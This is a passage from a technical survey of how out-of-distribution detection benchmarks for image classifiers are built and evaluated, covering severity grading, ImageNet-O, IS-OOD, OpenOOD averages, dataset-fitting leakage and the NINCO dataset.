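The scale is more useful within a single collection, where appearance varies less. Winkens and colleagues computed CLP for each CIFAR-100 class and used it to study contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell individual images apart as well as classes. Adding contrastive training to ordinary training improved detection along the whole scale, most for classes similar to those in CIFAR-10. But in Keshtmand and colleagues' experiments, contrastive training without class labels raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on house numbers from 89.1% to 90.8% and lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 87.5% to 78.4%.

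### Severity levels for 525 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, grade each new class by how confident the classifier under test is about it. Their OOD images come from ImageNet-21K. They remove classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K, including parts and wholes such as the pool ball and the pool table, and then build a separate benchmark for each classifier:

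1. Take 200 images of every remaining class, 150 for grading and 50 for testing.
2. Compute the classifier's average confidence, normally MSP, on the 150 grading images. This is the severity of the class.
3. Sort the classes by severity, and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
4. Keep 11 windows, spaced evenly from the least to the most severe, as levels 0 to 10.

If a classifier's average confidence is 0.25 on gaskets and 0.85 on viceroys, the viceroys come later in the list. Level 5 contains classes of median difficulty for that classifier.

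Galil and colleagues did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers. AUROC fell as severity rose, and was close to chance at level 10. This decline is expected, because the method sorts the classes by the same confidence that the detector uses. The differences between classifiers are more informative. Most OOD classes appeared at all 11 levels across the classifiers, so a class among the easiest for one network can be among the hardest for another. A few classes, including the viceroy butterfly, reached level 10 for most or all classifiers. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

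A vision transformer called ViT-L/32-384 performed best at every level, but the ranking of the other classifiers changed with the level. The rankings at levels 5 and 6 were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between levels 0 and 10 was only 0.38.

The benefit of a method could also depend on severity:

- Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped most up to level 3. Above that, distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, usually helped more. Some of the benefit of pretraining probably comes from prior exposure to the OOD classes.
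- The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses classes with similar descriptions, since both "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" contain the word "butterfly".
- ODIN improved the AUROC of ViT-L/32-384 by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, but it made some other classifiers worse.

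A single average over all new classes would hide these differences. However, each classifier is tested on its own selection of classes, so two classifiers' results at level 5 describe different images. Galil and colleagues argue that classifiers can still be compared at level 10. If classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than B does on B's, then A must also beat B on B's hardest classes, because those can't be harder for A than A's own. This is only approximately true, because the method sorts classes by average confidence, and the class with the highest average does not always have the lowest AUROC.

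### ImageNet-O and the network that selected it

A fixed test set avoids that problem, but using a network to select the images can bias the comparison. In 2021, Hendrycks and others published ImageNet-O, a collection of hard new classes for ImageNet classifiers. According to Galil and colleagues, "hard" was defined by how much one ResNet-50 struggled to detect the images with MSP. Every other classifier they tested did better on ImageNet-O than that ResNet-50, and many did quite well.

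Images selected to fool a ResNet-50 are not especially hard for a large version of CLIP. In *ClusterMine* (2025), a detector that used this model's highest image-text similarity as its score had an AUROC of 90.7% on both ImageNet-O, which contains such images, and ImageNet-OOD, whose developers did not choose images to fool a network. Its AUROC was lower, at 84.0%, on NINCO, another set of new classes that people had checked by hand.

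The ResNet-50 therefore scores poorly on ImageNet-O mostly because of how the images were selected, and its score is little guide to how it would handle new classes in general. Networks with a similar design and training probably share some of its mistakes, so the dataset may also put them at a disadvantage compared with a transformer. Galil and colleagues avoid favouring one network by applying the same selection procedure to each.

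### Splitting CLIP features into content and style

Another option is to grade the images with a network that is not being tested. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this with CLIP in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their benchmark, Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD), grades 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K by how far they are from ImageNet-1K, with separate scales for content and style.

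CLIP's features mix the two, and large photograph collections rarely come with labels for style. Long and colleagues learn the separation from text, where it is easy to change one and keep the other:

1. Write a standard text and two variants, for example "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a sketch of a dog".
2. Multiply CLIP's feature vector for each text by a matrix W. Call the first half of the result the semantic part and the second half the covariate part.
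3. Adjust W until the dog photo is closer to the dog sketch in the semantic part and closer to the cat photo in the covariate part. Keep W close to orthogonal, like a rotation, so that it loses no information.
4. Apply the same W to CLIP's image features, which CLIP has learned to align with its text features.

For the semantic part, step 3 reduces the quantity

dist(dog photo, dog sketch) − dist(dog photo, cat photo) + α

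where dist is the cosine distance between semantic parts and α is a fixed margin.

An image's semantic shift is the distance from its semantic part to that of the nearest ImageNet-1K image:

D_sem(x) = min dist(x_sem, t_sem), over all ID images t

Long and colleagues calculate the covariate shift in the same way, using the other half of the vector. In practice, they use the tenth-nearest ID image to reduce noise. They divide each scale into eight levels, giving a grid of 64 cells. As the semantic level rises, the images change from subspecies of familiar animals to unrelated things such as gaskets. As the covariate level rises, they change from sharp colour photographs to low-resolution monochrome pictures and synthetic images.

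To check the separation, Long and colleagues used each part to classify ImageNet-1K images by matching them to class names. The semantic part was 67.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the whole vector. The covariate part was only 7.3% accurate, but guessing would give 0.1%, so it still contains some information about content.

### How detectors respond to content and style

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. AUROC changed much less as covariate shift increased, and it usually fell.

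ImageNet-21K contains a limited range of styles, so they also made a synthetic version, Syn-IS. They used an image generator to combine ImageNet-21K class names with 51 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and papercut, and produced 5,000 images per cell. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each one-level increase in shift. DICE keeps only the most important weights in the classifier's last layer, GradNorm measures the size of a gradient with respect to the network's weights, and RankFeat removes the dominant component from the features.

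| Detector | Content, ImageNet-21K | Style, ImageNet-21K | Content, Syn-IS | Style, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| DICE | +4.5 | −1.3 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

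Seven steps separate the lowest and highest levels, so MSP's slope of 5.6 amounts to a total change of about 39 points. The total change is about 9 points for GradNorm and about 6 for RankFeat.

Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat rely on low-level features that CLIP does not extract. This is less convincing for GradNorm, because it responded to content in Syn-IS about as strongly as most of the other methods did. Long and colleagues also point out that GradNorm tends to flag images when the classifier spreads its probability evenly. Many ImageNet-21K photographs contain several objects, which can cause this even spread at any semantic level, while the generated images usually contain one. RankFeat responded weakly on both sets.

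On Syn-IS, more covariate shift made detection easier for five of the eight detectors. Long and colleagues explain this by saying that a moderate change in style makes detection harder because it interferes with the features that would reveal a new class, while an extreme style such as papercut is so conspicuous that the detector flags the image for the style itself.

### Why IS-OOD and ImageNet-OOD disagree

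Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors. The developers of ImageNet-OOD concluded that newer detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to a new class. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | ImageNet-OOD | IS-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | 31,807 photographs, classes checked by hand | 11.6 million images, graded automatically |
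| Changes in style | Renditions of familiar classes (ImageNet-R) | Variation within ImageNet-21K, and 51 generated styles |
| Distance from ImageNet-1K | One distance, from a network trained without labels | Separate distances for content and style, from CLIP |
| Comparison | New classes against new styles at equal distance | Change in AUROC per level |

The range of styles probably matters most. ImageNet-OOD's conclusion is based on drawings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects, and ImageNet-21K has almost nothing comparable. Of the roughly one million images at IS-OOD's lowest semantic level, only 724 are in the upper half of the covariate scale. The photographs in IS-OOD therefore can't show how a detector responds to a familiar object in a very unfamiliar style. Syn-IS can, and most detectors did respond to style there, which is consistent with ImageNet-OOD's conclusion. Style affected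 the Mahalanobis detector slightly more than content did.

IS-OOD also covers a wider range of content. Its lowest semantic levels include many images that are hardly new, such as those of the "African bush elephant", when ImageNet-1K already has an "African elephant". No detector should score much above 50% on these. Part of the 40-point gain therefore comes from moving from images that are OOD in name only to images that show something new. ImageNet-OOD was built without such classes. MSP's AUROC was 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K but 79.5% on the images with larger semantic shifts, almost the same as its 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

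The slopes for content and style can't be compared directly because their levels have no common unit. Doubling the width of each style level would double the slope for style, even if the detectors stayed the same. ImageNet-OOD's single distance avoids this problem if the network used to compute it is equally sensitive to content and style.

Semantic and covariate shift also tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K. At the highest semantic level, 62% of the images are in the upper half of the covariate scale, compared with less than 0.1% at the lowest semantic level. Long and colleagues leave out cells with too few images, so their averages for different levels cover different parts of the grid. A pixel statistic might detect some of the images with the newest content by their appearance, but they tested no pixel statistics, so IS-OOD does not show how much of the rise in AUROC depends on learned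 features.

The results are compatible. Detection becomes easier as a new class becomes less like the familiar ones, and many detectors also flag drastic changes in style. IS-OOD's results on photographs are weak evidence against ImageNet-OOD's conclusion because the photographs include so few such changes.

### The problem of grading images with a network

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" and assume that it was trained on enough data to score every image in the benchmark accurately. Using a separate network avoids the bias of ImageNet-O, which used one of the networks under test to select its images. But CLIP and the ResNet-50 may still share weaknesses. If neither has features that distinguish two species of butterfly, the semantic shift measured with CLIP will be small and the ResNet-50 will fail to detect it. Agreement between the scale and the detectors would then partly result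 from these shared weaknesses.

The scale may also favour detectors that work in a similar way. IS-OOD measures the distance to a near neighbour in CLIP's feature space, and KNN measures the same kind of distance in the ResNet-50's feature space. KNN had the steepest slope for content of all eight detectors. On the images with larger semantic shifts, KNN scored 78.7%, less than one point behind MSP, but on ImageNet-OOD it was about 20 points behind. The two studies used different networks, which could also explain some of this difference.

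Compressed file length can grade images without a network, but it explained almost none of the difference in detection for datasets with nearly the same average length. Any scale for new classes needs some representation of content, from either a network or people. A benchmark can reduce the circularity by grading the same images with several unrelated networks and checking whether the ranking of detectors changes.

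### Hard and soft OOD for vision-language models

In October 2026, Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, proposed a formal definition of hard OOD data for models such as CLIP. Their detector scores an image by its highest cosine similarity to any ID class name. Let m be the average score of ID images and m′ that of OOD images. The gap is

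γ = m − m′

For a chosen margin η, the OOD data are soft if γ ≥ η and hard if γ ≤ η. They are strictly hard if γ is negative, meaning OOD images match the ID class names better on average than ID images do.

Suppose that ID images average 0.30, house numbers 0.20 and closely related new species 0.29. With a margin of 0.05, the house numbers are soft because their gap from the ID average is 0.10, and the new species are hard because their gap is only 0.01.

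For soft OOD data, Sekeh and Wisell prove that

AUROC ≥ η² / (η² + ν)

where ν is the sum of the variances of the ID and OOD scores. This holds for scores of any distribution, so it is cautious. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are d standard deviations apart, the best guarantee is d²/(d² + 2). At d = 2 it promises an AUROC of 67%, while the true value is 92%. At d = 1 it promises only 33%, which is worse than guessing.

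For hard OOD data, they consider a detector that accepts images with a similarity of at least ℓ, where ℓ is below m − η. They prove two minimums:

share of ID images accepted ≥ (m − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

share of OOD images accepted ≥ (m − η − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

With m = 0.30, η = 0.05 and ℓ = 0.20, the detector must accept at least 12.5% of ID images and 6.25% of hard OOD images. Sekeh and Wisell conclude that no threshold that retains the ID data can reliably reject hard OOD data.

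The theorem proves less than that, because it gives only minimums for the two rates. A detector could accept 99% of ID images and 7% of OOD images without violating either minimum. The theorem also does not cover thresholds between m − η and m. Suppose all ID images score between 0.299 and 0.301 and all OOD images between 0.289 and 0.291. The gap of 0.01 makes the OOD data hard, but a threshold of 0.295 separates the two sets perfectly. Whether a detector can separate them depends on the gap relative to the spread of the scores, but the definition uses only the gap.

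The result for strictly hard data does limit what the detector can achieve:

AUROC ≤ ν / (ν + γ²)

If the OOD average is two standard deviations above the ID average, with equal spreads, the AUROC can't exceed 33%.

Sekeh and Wisell also prove that OOD images are hard if their features are close enough to those of ID images. This result is of little use for CLIP before further training, because CLIP's image and text features have low similarity even when the text names the image correctly. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not establish which real datasets are hard by this definition.

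Data can be hard in this sense and still be easy for a simple statistic to detect. Black-and-white copies of the ID photographs would probably match the class names almost as well as the originals, so they would be hard for this detector. A measure of colour saturation, however, would separate most of them from the originals.

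## Building a benchmark that easy shifts cannot dominate

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, sorts its OOD datasets into near and far groups and reports a separate average for each. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, the near group contains SSB-hard (49,000 photographs of 980 classes from ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 images checked by hand). The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

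Most OOD datasets in earlier work would fall into the far group. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 34 used house numbers as OOD data, 29 used handwritten digits and 23 used LSUN scenes.

OpenOOD's groups are only a rough guide to which datasets are easy or hard to detect. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to groups by how well detectors did on them, so near-OOD is harder there partly because of how the groups were chosen. None of OpenOOD's 40 methods is a pixel statistic, so the groups don't show which datasets a simple statistic could detect.

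The table gives the AUROC of four post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The last column is the mean over the five datasets, calculated from the group averages.

| Detector | Near | Far | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% | 82.5% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 84.4% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 88.7% |

An overall mean mostly reflects the easier datasets, because three of the five datasets are far, as are four of the six used with CIFAR-10. KNN and ViM beat MSP overall but do worse on the near group. ASH leads MSP by 10.5 points on the far group but by only 2.2 on the near group.

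### How two detectors can tie on average

Even a near tie can hide large differences. The following AUROC figures come from *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026), which tested detectors on 11 ImageNet classifiers. These figures are for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 SWAG. GEN is a score computed from the classifier's output probabilities.

| OOD images | Group | ViM | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
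| SSB-hard | near | 76.48% | 80.64% |
| NINCO | near | 90.24% | 88.84% |
| iNaturalist | far | 99.25% | 97.50% |
| Textures | far | 89.43% | 89.12% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 96.13% | 94.74% |
| Mean | | 90.31% | 90.17% |

ViM wins on four datasets by less than two points each and loses on SSB-hard by more than four. The overall winner depends on how we average the results. If the near and far groups each count for half, GEN leads by 89.26% to 89.15%.

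On the original ResNet-50, ViM averages 84.36% and GEN 84.30%, but GEN is seven points ahead on SSB-hard and almost four ahead on NINCO. ViM makes up the difference mainly on Textures, where it scores 97.53% to GEN's 85.24%. Without Textures, GEN would lead by three points. Lee and Kang used the test sets to choose one setting for each of these detectors, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

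### Learning to recognise a dataset

A detector can also score well because its developers fitted it to part of the OOD data. The usual safeguard is to test it on different images from the same OOD dataset. This shows whether the detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise the dataset as a whole.

Lee and Kang measured how much of the gain from fitting survives on an unfamiliar dataset. Besides the 11 ImageNet classifiers, they used six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, three times each. Their experiment has four steps:

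1. Split the ID validation images into halves A and B, and split each OOD dataset in half too.
2. Fit a detector on A and the first half of one OOD dataset, for example Textures. Test it on B and the second half of Textures.
3. Fit the same kind of detector on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. Test it on the same images as in step 2.
4. Repeat this for every OOD dataset and average the results. The drop in AUROC between steps 2 and 3 is the part of the score that came from having seen the dataset.

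For comparison, they needed a good score that uses no OOD data at all. Their VarRatio score is

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and the variance is taken over the classes. A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from most others, which gives a small minimum, a large variance and therefore a low score.

The table gives the average AUROC. "Usual test" means step 2 and "unseen dataset" means step 3, except that in the second row "usual test" means choosing the constant on one designated validation dataset and testing on every OOD dataset.

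| What the developers fit to OOD data | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, from a validation dataset | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, from the tested dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear weights on 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
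| Linear weights on the network's features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| A small neural network on the features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on features appears to beat VarRatio by almost ten points, but on an unseen dataset it leads by only 2.5. On CIFAR-100, an apparent lead of almost 14 points becomes a deficit of six. FPR95 changes even more. Under the usual test, the ImageNet detector accepts 5% of OOD images, but it accepts 35% of those from an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the rate rises from 26% to 80%.

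The fitted detector's drop on ImageNet was largest for SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, at 15 points, and smallest for OpenImage-O, at about three. Under the usual test, the detector had looked most impressive on SSB-hard.

### Why the fit does not carry over

A detector that uses features can learn which familiar classes a particular OOD dataset resembles. If the OOD images used for fitting are mostly plants whose features lie close to the ImageNet class "daisy", the detector can learn to treat closeness to "daisy" as a sign that an image is OOD. This will help it catch more plants from the same dataset, but it won't help it detect an unfamiliar kitchen tool.

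Lee and Kang tested this explanation with the list of distances from an image to every class. In one version, they kept the distances in a fixed order, so a linear detector could give the distance to "daisy" its own weight. In the other, they sorted the distances from smallest to largest, which keeps the same numbers but hides which class each belongs to. On ImageNet, the drop on unseen datasets was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. The fixed order gave the larger drop on all 17 networks. Some of the drop remained after sorting, so knowledge of the classes explains much of it but not all.

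Ordinary overfitting, where a model has too many weights for its data, does not explain the result. Lee and Kang fitted networks of increasing size to the same 13 summary scores. The largest, with about 540,000 weights, reached 89.8% on unseen datasets, while a linear fit with 13 weights reached 90.2%.

For a linear detector, they also derived a formula for the loss. As in the example of the two bell curves, let d be the distance between the ID and OOD averages in standard deviations. Then

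d(fitted to dataset t) − d(fitted to the others) = ‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

Here Δ_t is the displacement from the ID average to the average of dataset t, scaled by the covariance of the features, and θ_t is the angle between this displacement and the average displacement of the other datasets. If the displacement has length 3 and cos θ_t is 0.5, a detector fitted to dataset t reaches d = 3 (an AUROC of 98%), while one fitted to the other datasets reaches d = 1.5 (86%).

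The cosine averaged 0.42 when the detector's inputs contained information about which classes were near and 0.91 when they did not. Datasets therefore deviate from the ID images in quite different directions when we consider the classes, but in fairly similar directions when we ignore them. Across 274 combinations of inputs and networks, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

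Tuning a single constant was harmless because it gave the detector almost no way to learn such a direction. The constant α sets the balance in the score

min_c d_c(x) − α Var_c d_c(x)

and neither term reveals which class is near. Lee and Kang chose α from a fixed list of 26 values, using the validation dataset that OpenOOD designates, which is OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. The difference between the two tests was at most 0.02 points. Both validation datasets are also among the test datasets, so the check is not completely independent. Tuning also brought little benefit, since the tuned score was only 0.3 points above VarRatio on ImageNet and slightly below it on CIFAR-100.

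Fitting the detector to a wider range of OOD data reduces the problem. With distances in a fixed order on ImageNet, the drop shrank from 13.7 points when the detector was fitted to one other dataset to 8.3 when it was fitted to four. The drop was still shrinking at four, so we can't tell from these experiments how many datasets would be enough.

### Testing on datasets that played no part in fitting

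Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a similar safeguard called OD-test, which uses three datasets. They train on the first, choose the rule for accepting or rejecting images by comparing the first with the second, and test whether the rule separates the first from the third. They tested each method on 308 combinations of datasets and gave ID and OOD images equal weight, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

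A network trained directly to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on new images from both, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. ODIN was the best method on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

Holding out a dataset is a fair test only if the remaining datasets come from different sources. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 35 come from Species, a collection of photographs from the iNaturalist website, and two more come directly from iNaturalist. OpenOOD's iNaturalist dataset comes from the same website. If iNaturalist is held out but NINCO is not, the detector is still fitted to photographs from the same source. Holding out all images from one source together would be safer.

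### Running pixel baselines first

OD-test also included a detector that uses no trained network. It compares a test image's raw pixels with those of the training images and flags the image if its nearest neighbours are too far away. Shafaei and colleagues found it more accurate on average than a threshold on MSP or the combined uncertainty of five networks. It matched or beat the deep methods on small, simple images but was little better than guessing on the larger ones. An average could therefore make deep detectors look unnecessary or hide how little they add on small images, depending on how many such images it includes.

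Running simple baselines before any deep detector would show which tests need learned features. Pixel colours separated four of the five standard OOD datasets from CIFAR-10, and brightness histograms detected every scan in several of the MRI tests. A benchmark designer could quickly run a colour histogram, a smoothness measure and compressed file size on each new dataset. The baselines should be calibrated on ID data alone and should flag unusually low values as well as high ones. A test that flagged only large files would miss images of house numbers, which compress to small files.

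If one of these baselines separates a dataset well, the dataset belongs in the easy group even if it contains new classes. Failure of all the baselines is weaker evidence that a dataset is hard, because another statistic might succeed.

### Taking ID and OOD images from one source

The most direct way to make pixel baselines fail is to take both sets of images from the same collection, for example by splitting the classes of a single dataset. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one such split. The ID data are ImageNet-10, whose classes mimic those of CIFAR-10 at higher resolution, and the OOD data are ImageNet-20, which has 20 similar classes from ImageNet.

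Recalcati and colleagues point out that holding out classes requires training a new classifier without them, so the test can't be used on existing classifiers. Zhang and colleagues add that the splits are often tiny, for example six CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and the other four as OOD. They consider these splits well suited to studying near-OOD detection but less representative of real use.

*ImageNet-OOD* takes the other option, drawing new classes from ImageNet-1K's parent collection. This works with existing classifiers and at a large scale, but the parent collection contains many photographs of objects from the ImageNet-1K classes under other labels.

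To discourage detectors from relying on style, OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" version counts damaged photographs, drawings and a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs as ID, so a detector loses points for flagging them. On ImageNet, this lowers MSP's AUROC on the near group from 76.0% to 60.8%. The smallest drop that Zhang and colleagues report is from 72.9% to 66.2%, for MOS, which arranges classes into groups.

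This test handles style by assuming that a detector should accept every changed image. But the classifier's accuracy is only 54.4% on the enlarged ID set, compared with 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A detector would lose points for rejecting the images the classifier got wrong, although many users would want it to reject them. The full-spectrum results are therefore more useful for measuring sensitivity to style than for judging how well a detector prevents mistakes.

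### Removing familiar objects from the OOD images

An image from a new class can still show something the classifier knows. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K. They ignored unclear cases and counted the share that contained an ImageNet-1K object:

| OOD dataset | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
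| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the whole class is familiar, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases the familiar object is incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

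Such images limit the score a detector can reach. Suppose a detector recognises every truly new image and treats the familiar objects in Species like any other ID image. Its AUROC would be

0.43 × 100% + 0.57 × 50% = 71.5%

Real detectors can exceed this kind of limit because the familiar object may be small or partly hidden, and the image may look unusual anyway. The same calculation gives 79.2% on SSB-hard, but ViM reached 88.0% with one of Lee and Kang's networks.

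The errors also favour weaker classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and its confidence counts as a detection mistake, while a ResNet-50 recognises nothing and its low confidence counts as a success. Removing images with familiar objects from Species lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the uncleaned dataset had also understated the difference between the two detectors.

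Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a ResNet-50 and concluded that SSB-hard was still usable. Testing only on the cleaned images raised MSP's AUROC by 9.3 points on Species but by only 3.5 on SSB-hard. But the order of the detectors changed. ASH was slightly ahead of MSP on all of SSB-hard, by 72.9% to 72.1%, while MSP led by 75.6% to 71.7% on the 208 images known to be clean. With so few images, this reversal is only suggestive, but it matters because SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet.

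Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid these errors. They chose 64 classes and checked every image themselves, with a classifier's top five guesses displayed to remind them what to look for. They removed doubtful cases and any image in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible. They also interpreted the ImageNet classes broadly. For example, they did not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD because the class name includes "orangutan", even though the scientific name given for the class refers only to the Bornean species.

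The NINCO researchers argue that people have to screen the images for familiar objects, because software that could reliably find those objects in difficult images would already have solved the detection problem. As a result, the dataset is small, and the researchers picked its classes by hand. NINCO also draws on many sources, including photographs of food and nursing homes, and only one of its classes comes from ImageNet-21K. The screening makes it cleaner in content than SSB-hard, but the mix of sources makes it less well controlled for style. No single dataset here is both large and free of these problems, so NINCO and SSB-hard should be reported separately even though both are near-OOD.

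### Choosing new classes by their meaning

Datasets with different class names may overlap in meaning, so the dataset an image came from is a poor guide to whether it is OOD. Recalcati and colleagues studied this with a ResNet-50 that recognises scenes from Places365. If the classifier labels an ImageNet photograph of a bed as "bedroom", most users would accept the answer, but a test that counts all of ImageNet as OOD would treat the classifier's confidence as a mistake.

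The benchmark uses two methods to decide which ImageNet classes count as familiar, or in-distribution (ID). The automatic method measures how closely each class is related to the Places365 classes in WordNet and counts the closest 56, 90 or 140 as ID. In the manual method, people judge whether an object is typical of a familiar scene. This method counts 356 ImageNet classes as ID and adds images from another scene collection to both the ID and out-of-distribution sets.

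The table gives AUROC. OODL fits a boundary around the ID images' features from one layer. Temperature scaling is ODIN without the change to the image.

| OOD test | MSP | Temperature scaling | ODIN | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.8% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, minus classes with matching names | 64.4% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| WordNet split, 140 classes as ID | 62.3% | 66.3% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
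| Manual split | 69.6% | 75.9% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

All four detectors look excellent on house numbers, and OODL is the best. A developer who chose a detector using house numbers would therefore have picked the worst one for the manual split.

Both kinds of split have weaknesses. WordNet paths connect a dog to other animals but miss the link between a bed and a bedroom. People can judge that link, but their labels may count a classifier's errors in its favor. For example, the scene classifier put many pets in a "veterinarian's office", apparently because Places365 has many pictures of pets there. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of their labels give credit for such errors, which could explain part of the higher scores on the manual split. They also tested only one classifier, so the reversal may not hold for others.

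Image generators give a benchmark designer more control over how the OOD images differ from the ID images. Long and colleagues used one to vary style. A designer could also make near-OOD images by asking for a closely related species with the same background and lighting as the ID images.

However, generated images come from a different source than photographs, so a detector may respond to traces of the generator instead of the new class. Making the ID images with the same generator would reduce this problem, and running pixel baselines would help show whether it remains. People would still have to confirm that each picture shows the intended class and no objects from the ID classes. Generated images are therefore better for testing one change at a time, while splits of real photographs are better for estimating performance in use.

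### Whether to keep the easy datasets

If easy datasets distort averages, one solution is to remove them. The case for removal is strongest when images are easy to detect only because of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images because they contain artificial noise that no camera produces. Easy datasets may also have influenced which methods researchers develop. Zhang and colleagues observe that detectors have improved more slowly on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, and suggest that developers' focus on far-OOD data may be partly responsible.

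The case for keeping easy images is that they occur in practice and deep detectors sometimes miss them, which a benchmark of only hard images would not reveal. A broken camera, for example, can produce a blank or noisy picture. Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide synthetic "unit tests", images that look nothing like photographs and are designed to expose specific weaknesses. Surprisingly many detectors struggled with them, in particular methods that did well on natural images. Energy and MSP also did poorly on the synthetic pictures in the food-sorting benchmark.

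Easy images that could occur in practice are therefore worth keeping, but in a separate set of unit tests with its own standard. An average is a poor measure for these tests too, because it can hide a complete failure on one kind of fault. If a detector accepts every image in one of 20 tests and none in the others, its mean FPR95 is only 5%. The highest FPR95 among the tests, 100%, would show the failure.

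A separate test also makes it possible to credit simple solutions. An engineer could use a pixel statistic to detect easy images and a deep detector for new classes. If each rejects at most 2.5% of ID images, together they reject at most 5%, so the combination can be compared fairly with a single detector set to reject the usual 5%.

### Why no detector wins everywhere

In 2021, Tajwar and others compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and found no method that was consistently best across dataset pairs. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with far more methods. On near-OOD images, KNN scores 90.6% to ASH's 75.3% when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, but only 71.1% to ASH's 78.2% when ImageNet is. The Gram detector, which came first of 22 on the food-sorting images, averages only 58.7% on OpenOOD's near group for CIFAR-10.

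The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of detector. In Lee and Kang's experiments, Energy's average AUROC over the same five OOD datasets ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% across 11 ImageNet classifiers. A ranking of detectors based on one classifier may therefore reverse with another.

Better engineering could remove some of these inconsistencies, but theory suggests that others will remain. In 2022, Fang and others proved that in several settings, no learning algorithm can approach the best possible detector for every OOD distribution that might occur. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, and argued that some of these may hold in practice. Their results rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector may still work on the images a particular user encounters.

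The difficulty arises because a detector that accepts 95% of ID images has to accept some region of the space of possible images. If all the images from an OOD source lie in that region, the detector accepts every one of them.

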